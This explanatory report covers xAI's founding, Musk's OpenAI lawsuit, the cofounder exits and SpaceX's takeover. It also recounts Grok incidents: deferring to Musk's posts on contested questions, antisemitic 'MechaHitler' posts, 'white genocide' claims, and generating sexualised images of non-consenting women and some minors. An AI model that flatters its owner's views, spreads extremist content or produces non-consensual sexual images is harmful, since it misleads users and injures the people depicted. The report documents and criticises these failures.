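# Leadership of xAI: Elon Musk, the founding team and its departures

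## Why did Elon Musk, who warned about AI, found an AI company?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company. Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded it in March 2023 together with eleven researchers. Its best-known product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Grok also answers posts on X, the social network that used to be Twitter. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and merged it with xAI in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. It kept the name xAI until July 2026, when it became SpaceXAI. Since October 2026 it has gone by SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. That last change began with a reply on X: a user asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed. A month earlier President Donald Trump had told the United Nations that American government documents would now say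 "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

Musk was warning about AI long before he founded xAI. In 2014 he compared work on AI to summoning a demon, a line that *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still featured as a quote of the day. Like a magician who feels sure he can command whatever he summons, people might deliberately build a system and then be unable to stop or correct it. The comparison is about this loss of control, not about other worries such as criminal misuse or unemployment.

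Musk helped start OpenAI a year after the remark, which makes it look less odd that he runs a large AI developer.

### The break with OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a better-than-human form of AI, safely and for the good of humanity. Musk put $38 million into it in its first years. Altman later told a jury that the founders had not thought AGI could be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

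The partnership broke down over control. Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take charge of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging the laboratory into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that February. He publicly cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. OpenAI started its for-profit business the following year, and Microsoft began to invest in it.

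Musk says he paid for a charity, and Altman and Brockman turned it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He says he stopped funding it because of deceptive conduct, the same kind that OpenAI's board noticed when it briefly fired Altman in 2023. OpenAI says that nobody promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this, wanted sole control and left when he did not get it. Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and put the organisation in a very difficult place.

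The 2018 proposal is awkward for Musk's version because he offered to run OpenAI as a for-profit subsidiary, so he can hardly object to for-profit subsidiaries in principle. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this at the trial. But the proposal does not show that Altman and Brockman kept their word to him, and the two accounts could both be true. Musk may have wanted control, and the others may have refused it, because neither side trusted the other with the technology.

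Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, accusing OpenAI of putting profit before its mission, and brought a federal case that August. By then he had a competing company, xAI, which had started in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a declared public purpose. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, within about three months of the first lawsuit.

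In November 2024 Musk asked the federal court to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. In February 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. That same month xAI and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion, and OpenAI refused. In April OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of using bad-faith tactics to slow down a rival. Twelve former OpenAI employees gave Musk some support, telling the court that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit board's control. In October it formed a new for-profit company in which the nonprofit holds 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent.

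The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk summed up the dispute by saying "it's not OK to steal a charity". He wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board and as much as $134 billion in what he called ill-gotten gains. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He testified for three days.

During cross-examination on 30 April, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them from scratch. Musk first said that AI companies generally do this to one another. Pressed on whether that meant yes, he said "Partly". The admission had consequences in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor,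 a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, and cited its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts. OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had to show that any harm came before 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first date is exactly three years before Musk filed the federal case, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the legal limit as three years.

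The court never ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduces. The judge said a substantial amount of evidence supported their finding on timing. OpenAI called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance. The dates lend that some support, because if the harm was done by the summer of 2021, Musk waited to sue until OpenAI was famous and he had a rival to promote. But delay is weak evidence of motive, and it has no bearing on whether his grievance was sound.

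Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). One part of the case was still open after the verdict, on whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money for OpenAI (SFist, 2026). A week later, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase on those claims.

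His companies have two more cases against OpenAI. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed that suit in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, and xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the other, X Corp. and xAI allege that Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

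### The case for xAI

Musk would not go back to OpenAI because of the quarrel, and he justified building more AI, despite his fear of it, with an argument about safety. When he presented xAI in July 2023, he said that its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe and that its AI would be "maximally truth-seeking". He said a politically correct AI would be "incredibly dangerous" and gave the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its crew. The sequel explains that HAL did this because its orders conflicted. Its makers had designed it to report accurately, and the US government then had it hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who were awake.

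The argument is stronger than the slogan suggests. Developers shape a chatbot by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. If they reward the acceptable answer even when the model's own information points to a different one, the model gets practice in giving answers that its calculations do not support. That is a bad habit to build into a system that people will one day have to supervise by asking it questions. If a model reports what it has worked out, welcome or not, people have some chance of catching its mistakes and plans. Someone who disagrees with Musk on every public question could still want a model that does not shade its answers to please its developer.

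Musk also argues that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to keep humanity around, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

By 2023 OpenAI and Google were already racing to build powerful AI, and Musk could not stop either. If powerful AI is coming anyway, a worried person who stays out avoids blame but has no say in the result. By taking part, that person can choose how at least one of the leading systems is trained, hire researchers who would otherwise work for someone else, and be taken seriously when governments ask the industry for advice. Musk concluded that it was better to take part than to watch. Many people at other AI companies reason the same way about their own employers.

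The claim about motives is the weakest part of the argument. An AI could know everything that is true without caring what happens to people, and knowing exactly what hurts them would not give it a reason to avoid hurting them. Curiosity would not be enough to protect people either. Biologists who find mice fascinating still harm them in experiments. An AI that kept people because they were interesting might keep only a few or experiment on them, and it would have no reason to keep any once it found a more interesting use for the same resources. If Musk wants an AI that values people, someone has to build that value in deliberately.

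Honesty is still a worthwhile goal despite this objection, because honest reports are useful to human overseers whatever the system's goals are. But it is hard to train for, because a company can only reward what its graders take to be true. On contested subjects, that gives the company's owner considerable influence over what counts as true. In July 2025, for instance, xAI altered Grok after Musk had complained that its answers were too liberal.

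The objection to joining the AI race is that another competitor speeds it up. A new and very rich one bids up the price of researchers and chips and gives every other laboratory one more reason to release its next model early. Musk's testimony about distillation strengthens this objection. A company that learns partly from the leader's outputs advances the frontier less than one that does everything itself, but it also shortens the lead that would allow a cautious leader to slow down.

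The case for joining the AI race depends on xAI being able to affect the outcome. Musk's defenders can argue that one more company hardly matters when several large laboratories are already competing. That may be true, but a company too small to affect the speed of the race is probably also too small to affect its outcome. If xAI is large enough to affect the outcome, its effect on speed must be weighed against the good it might do.

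### What he has said since 2023

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023, and later that month he signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, and no pause followed. His signature is consistent with two readings. Critics could easily see a latecomer trying to make the leaders wait for him, while a kinder reading is that he wanted a general pause but prepared in case it didn't happen.

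Musk's support for California's SB 1047 is stronger evidence that his concern is real, because the bill could have burdened his own company. It would have required developers of the largest models, including xAI, to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. OpenAI opposed it. In August 2024 Musk posted that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, and he pointed to his long record of favouring AI regulation. The governor vetoed it the next month.

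Musk's estimate of the danger barely changed between 2024 and 2026, even as AI systems became vastly more capable and his own company went from a newcomer to part of SpaceX. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 percent and said the good outcome was still more likely. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him 10 to 20 percent, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Cruz's account is second-hand, and the number is a guess in any case.

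At the trial in spring 2026, Musk testified that AI could kill everyone. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cut the subject off and ruled that existential risk (human extinction or something close to it) was outside the scope of the case. On the last day of testimony, she told the lawyers that the entire trial was "a giant irony".

By the autumn, Musk was sometimes joking about the danger of AI. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September (TRT Haber, *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*), he was asked whether AI could bring about the end of humanity. He said that he hated to disappoint anyone, but we would all die one day anyway. Topçu (2026), in *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*, took this as humour. He was serious again in October, when he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that AI may be an existential threat to humanity, as Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект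 экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026) reports. At the start of December, RT's *Маск* (2026) reported on an interview with the magazine *Tablet* in which he listed AI with natural disaster and world war among the things that could always bring humanity to the edge of extinction.

Musk's proposed remedy for the dangers of AI has changed. In 2023 he asked every laboratory to stop, and in 2024 he backed a proposed law that would have bound them all, including his own. In August 2026, speaking to Cursor's staff for the first time since SpaceX bought the company, he said that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that xAI therefore has to build it before anyone else does. The Information, a technology news site, reported the remark. Landymore (2026) retells it with open contempt in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*,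 asking why it matters who builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it.

The answer follows from the argument of 2023. If control of an AI system is going to fail, the only protection left is the values the system already has, and its builder chooses those. On that view, being first matters a great deal. But it also means that Musk is relying on xAI to give Grok the right character in advance, and no longer on people being able to correct a mistake afterwards, as he still could when he was asking for pauses and regulation. xAI is meant to do this through truth-seeking, which does not by itself include caring about people.

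## Who founded xAI, who has left, and who runs it now?

Musk hired most of his eleven cofounders from companies xAI would compete with. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as did three of the others. Jimmy Ba came from the University of Toronto. In 2014 he co-wrote the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, in many small steps, and Adam calculates a separate step size for each number from its recent history. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 95,000 times, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

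None of the eleven is still at xAI. The table lists them in the order they left. A dash in the last column means that neither the person's own reason for leaving nor their next job appears in Nolan's *X-odus* (2026), Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* or The Next Web's article on the exits.

| Cofounder | Came from | Role at xAI | Left | Own reason or next job |
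|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure | June 2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Research | February 2025 | — |
| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Founded Babuschkin Ventures |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | Research | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Google | Head of the reasoning team | February 2026 | — |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Head of research and safety | February 2026 | — |
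| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Macrohard, a project to build AI agents | February 2026 | — |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Research | March 2026 | — |
| Guodong Zhang | Google DeepMind | Head of Grok Imagine, the image and video tool | March 2026 | — |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google DeepMind | Pretraining (the first stage of training) and coding | March 2026 | — |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Musk's deputy for operations | March 2026 | — |

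Only three of them left before 2026, and the other eight left within three months. AI researchers change jobs often, as Nolan notes, but the scale of the exits at xAI was still unusual.

Kosic came to xAI from OpenAI in May 2023 and went back in June 2024. In 2026 he moved to Project Prometheus, a start-up Jeff Bezos founded to apply AI to engineering and other work in the physical world.

Babuschkin's exit mattered more, because he was xAI's chief engineer and had led the founding team. At DeepMind he had worked on AlphaStar, a program that beat professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. He left xAI in August 2025, a month after Grok had praised Hitler on X, and started a venture capital firm, Babuschkin Ventures. He said it would support AI safety research and invest in AI start-ups. He did not present his exit as a protest, and his wish to fund safety research doesn't necessarily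 mean he thought badly of xAI. It does show that he saw useful safety work to be done from outside a large AI developer. Musk, who had justified xAI as a way to make AI safer, had rejected that option for himself in 2023.

### Two mergers and a rebuild

Musk has twice combined xAI with another of his companies. Until March 2025, X was a separate business with its own chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. On 28 March, xAI bought it in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debts. Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its share sale, classes this merger and the later one with SpaceX as transactions between companies under common control.

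The top of the company stayed the same, but the level below it changed. Yaccarino went from running a company to running part of an AI developer. She left in July 2025, and seven months later nobody had replaced her. The finance chief, Mike Liberatore, and the general counsel, Robert Keele, also left that summer, and the head of product engineering had left by February 2026.

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in another stock deal, which valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary, which gave SpaceX's managers authority over it. Musk remained above them as SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

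SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but investors who dislike what Musk does with Grok cannot outvote him. The Class A shares on offer carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and their holders alone elect a majority of the board. SpaceX calculated that Musk would have about 82.4 percent of all votes after the sale, nearly all through Class B shares, and could therefore decide the remaining board seats as well. It also planned to use the exemptions from Nasdaq's governance rules available to companies with a controlling shareholder.

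Several cofounders had begun to leave just before this. Yang left in January. Wu announced his departure on 9 February, a week after the purchase, and Ba announced his the next day. On 11 February Musk told staff that xAI would now have four teams: Grok's chatbot and voice products, coding, Imagine, and Macrohard, which aimed to create a software company run by AI agents. He posted the meeting publicly on X. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he told them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

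The plan lasted about a month. Pohlen, whom Musk had just put in charge of Macrohard, left within weeks, and xAI reportedly paused the project (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). On 12 March Zhang announced that he had left too, and Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). Musk said Tesla had once gone through something similar. He also apologised to the many talented people xAI had turned down, and said he and a colleague were going back through the old applications.

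When Musk admitted this, Tesla shareholders were already suing him, claiming that he had steered their money into his own private venture. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI in January at a valuation of about $230 billion. The Next Web argues that Musk's candour about xAI's products helped the shareholders' case.

Kroiss and Nordeen left later that month. In April Michael Nicolls, who had been running Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became xAI's president. In a memo to staff seen by Business Insider, he described the company as "clearly behind" its competitors, called the training performance of its computers "embarrassingly low" and promised a large improvement within two months. He was referring to how little useful training xAI gets out of its chips, a serious problem for a company whose main advantage is the number of chips it owns.

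Nicolls filled the vacancies with recent hires and people from SpaceX. Devendra Chaplot, who had joined the month before, took over pretraining. Two engineers hired from the coding company Cursor in March took over xAI's products. A director of software engineering at SpaceX took over computing infrastructure, and the director of Starlink's software took over data. Anthony Armstrong, by then the finance chief, left the same month.

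### Why the cofounders left

Musk attributes the departures to the company's growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the *New York Times*, reports that he told the February meeting that some employees suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. This is often true of start-ups, but six of his eleven cofounders had already left or resigned when he announced the new structure. Of the five who remained, Zhang was in charge of image generation, Kroiss of coding and Pohlen of Macrohard, so cofounders were running three of the four areas that Musk had just made the core of the company. It is hard to see why he would have built the new structure around people he considered unsuited to it, so either he changed his mind about them very quickly or they lost confidence in him.

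The main rival explanation is that the researchers left because they were tired of Musk pressing them for better models. The Next Web writes that Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve model performance. Nolan mentions friction over the pace of product development, and cites a *Financial Times* report that Musk was frustrated that too few people were using Grok's "companions", chatbots with invented personalities. None of this comes from a named person. In his farewell post, as Nolan describes it, Ba thanked Musk and promised to keep in touch with his former colleagues.

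SpaceX had paid for xAI in shares and hoped to list them on the stock market as early as June, so a cofounder with a stake in xAI had good reason to avoid a public quarrel. A departing cofounder would probably give a friendly farewell whether or not the reports of tension are right.

A related explanation is that the cofounders were disillusioned with the product, and there is good evidence that it was weak. Musk conceded in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nicolls made the same point about the whole company in the memo. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said some xAI employees preferred Anthropic's Claude to Grok for their own coding. The Next Web infers the cofounders' motives from this weakness, arguing that researchers had little reason to stay and rebuild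 something their own boss had written off. That may be true of Kroiss and Nordeen, but most of the others had left before Musk wrote it off.

The pay available elsewhere probably made it easier for the cofounders to leave, but it probably wasn't the cause. Meta has reportedly offered top researchers as much as $300 million over four years, and anyone with these cofounders' records could expect good offers. But Kosic is the only one known to have gone straight to a large competitor, and he left in 2024, well before the rush.

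Yang left because of his health and Babuschkin because he wanted to start his own firm, and there is no good reason to doubt either explanation. Together with Kosic's return to OpenAI, these exits show that a count of eleven departures overstates how many people walked out on Musk.

The timing is the best evidence of why the others left. Seven cofounders left in the eight weeks after SpaceX bought xAI, and in that time Musk reorganised the company once and then announced that he was starting again. Separate personal reasons are unlikely to explain so many exits so close together. The merger, the pressure to catch up and the prospect of shares they could soon sell all came at the same time, and nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered. Musk lost people he had just appointed to leadership roles, so it is hard to believe the exits were planned.

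### Who runs xAI now

As of December 2026, Musk still runs xAI, and the people directly under him come from SpaceX and Cursor. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president and chief operating officer, has formally helped oversee xAI's operations since the merger, Lazarus reported in June in *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts to run his $1.25 trillion empire* (2026). xAI's president is Nicolls, and its chief product officer is Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders.

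SpaceX managers have also moved into less senior jobs at xAI. In June Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, took over the team of several hundred specialists who help train Grok in subjects such as finance and science. He replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Musk later replaced several of the people building the data centres with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses after concerns about the civil engineering, according to anonymous sources cited in The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*.

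This makes sense for part of the work. SpaceX is good at construction and logistics, which are what it takes to build a data centre quickly. Its prospectus says that the first cluster of machines at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, was running after 122 days, and the first at Colossus II after 91. Training a better model is different because nobody can schedule it in advance, and experience with satellites is not an obvious preparation for it.

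Musk bought that experience instead. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. It completed the purchase in mid-August, paying about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025. When Musk first spoke to Cursor's staff, he told them that xAI had fallen behind and that he was not used to losing, according to anonymous accounts that Pearl (2026) retells in *Not 'Used to Losing'*. By then 45 people had left Cursor since April, but it had hired more people than it lost.

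The new priorities have led to layoffs on other teams. In November xAI laid off around 60 people, most of the group behind Grok Imagine, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Grok Imagine had been one of the four core areas in February. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* reports that users can still generate pictures and videos, but only a few employees remain to maintain the tool, and that xAI is concentrating on coding and on an agent called Grok Bot.

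xAI now rents computing power to its competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the original Colossus, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). ICT Business lists Google and the start-up Reflection AI as customers too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that computing contracts signed in the second quarter of 2026 brought in $1.6 billion that quarter, out of $2.56 billion in revenue for SpaceX's whole AI business, including X. More than 60 percent of the revenue therefore came from renting out machines, and the rest came from Grok, advertising and other sources.

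Renting computing power to Anthropic, one of the companies Musk is trying to overtake, is in tension with what he told Cursor's staff in August, that xAI has to build uncontrollable AI before anyone else does. The arrangement could still help him if the income speeds up xAI more than the extra machines speed up Anthropic. SpaceX intends to train its next large model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, which it is still expanding. But Anthropic's payments of $3.75 billion a quarter would cover only about 24% of the $15.8 billion SpaceX spent on buildings and equipment for AI in the second quarter.

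## How has Musk shaped Grok, and what went wrong?

A company can change a chatbot's politics through its training data, the ratings people give its answers, or its system prompt. Training data is the text a model learns from, so dropping some sources and adding others changes what the model treats as normal or true. Later, the developer pays people to score the model's answers and trains it further to give the kind they prefer. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Rewriting it takes minutes, whereas retraining a large model can take weeks or months.

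Nearly all the public evidence about Grok concerns its prompts, because xAI began publishing them in May 2025 but keeps its training data private. PolitiFact reports that Musk spent weeks in the summer of 2025 promising to overhaul Grok, which he criticized for "parroting legacy media". The overhaul may have included retraining, but outsiders can't check.

### How Grok's political answers changed

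Musk has publicly promised some of the corrections. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing worry of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The *New York Times* tried to measure the overall effect by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its programming interface. Reporters ran the questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different times, which in effect recreated older versions of the chatbot, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the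 questions to the right, especially those about government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

This is good evidence that the prompts mattered, but 41 questions are not many, and a shift to the right does not establish where Grok ended up. The third of answers that moved left suggests that prompts control a model imprecisely. xAI could tell Grok to be politically incorrect, but its answers then depended on what it had learned in training. Grok did not reliably support Musk either. *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* reports that it advised him that July against founding a political party, citing his 55 percent unfavourable rating.

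Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. When the news agency AFP asked it whether people should colonise Mars, Grok first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject, then gave his opinion as its main response, according to SpaceDaily. Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, found the same thing when he asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. When he asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok checked the polls, then searched Musk's posts and noted that the latest ones didn't mention the election.

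A hidden instruction could explain this, but Grok may have done it without one. A model that has learned who owns its maker might look up the owner's opinion when asked what "you" support. This explanation fits Howard's questions better than it fits the question about Mars, which did not ask for Grok's own opinion. In either case, looking up Musk's opinion is a strange way for a "maximally truth-seeking" system to research a contested question.

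### "White genocide", May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports.

Two days later xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI did not name the person. Grok told users that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". But chatbots often invent such details, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly warns against relying on Grok's account.

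A changed prompt is a plausible cause, since it would explain why the same topic suddenly appeared in many unrelated conversations and then disappeared. Outsiders could not verify who changed it or why. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, after X users discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spread misinformation.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing the prompts was a real improvement. Few large AI companies did so at the time; *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found Anthropic to be one of the others. The first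 published version told Grok to be "extremely skeptical".

That same month, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did not at first say whether the 14 May change was responsible.

### "MechaHitler", July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice the difference. Over that weekend xAI changed the published prompt, instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as PolitiFact reports. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took the chatbot offline.

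Musk said that week that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. On 12 July xAI apologised for what it called "horrific behavior". It said an update to the code that feeds the Grok account on X had brought back some old instructions by mistake. xAI's engineers tested the instructions to find which ones caused the bad posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of the lines they blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account to fix it.

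This explanation is much more specific than the one in May, and removing one line at a time and watching the output is a sound way to find the cause. But outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of the result. xAI said the lines came from separate code, so people reading the published prompt probably could not have spotted them.

Two parts of the apology are less convincing. xAI presented the return of the old lines as an accident, but only days before it had deliberately added a very similar line about political incorrectness to the published prompt. It also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Neither of the quoted lines mentions Hitler, so the model must have learned elsewhere what to say when it was no longer avoiding offence. A better-trained model given the same instructions might only have been rude.

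Other chatbots have failed in similar ways. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to bait Microsoft's Tay into praising Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft took Tay down. xAI went ahead with its planned launch of Grok 4 the day after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

Turkey reacted most strongly, though mainly because Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation and a court restricted access to Grok's posts, according to eWeek. The American government went ahead with its plans to use xAI's models, and on 14 July, two days after the apology, the Department of Defense announced a contract worth up to $200 million.

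### Sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Some of the people were children. Grok posted the results publicly.

The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a *New York Times* estimate that Grok generated and posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41 percent of them sexualised images of women. That is about 1.8 million sexualised images, or more than 8,000 an hour. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) reports another analysis, which found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single 24-hour period in early January. The two hourly rates are close enough to trust their order of magnitude.

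The number of images of children is much less certain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 23,000 or more from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined 20,000 images from the last week of December and found that 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty of the images showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, a rate that would give about 6,600 in 4.4 million images. The two groups covered different periods and used different definitions, and both had to judge ages by eye.

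On 9 January xAI stopped the Grok account on X from posting images for non-paying users, but anyone could still use the editing feature elsewhere on X and in Grok's app. On 14 January xAI said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it blocked users from generating such images "where it's illegal". Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok in early February and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even after users had warned that the subjects did not consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that Grok was still hosting such deepfakes in June.

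Musk first treated the trend as a joke. On 2 January he posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. When Britain's prime minister raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. On 14 January he said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His denial covered only nudity, while most of the reported pictures of children on X showed them in scant clothing. A week earlier, AI Forensics had reported that nearly a tenth of about 800 items it examined from Grok's website and app showed very young-looking people in sexual scenes.

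xAI's position is that the people who ask for illegal images are responsible for them. X warned that it would treat them like anyone who uploads illegal material, and in July 2026 xAI sued an American man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Those users deserve the blame they get. But xAI built the tool and published its output, and a company with millions of users can expect some of them to try this. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

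### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Neither Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, nor the EU's regulator has reached a decision about the images. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so the case is about X as a platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. After X fixed a gap in its age checks, Ofcom set aside the part about children's access to pornography without making a finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

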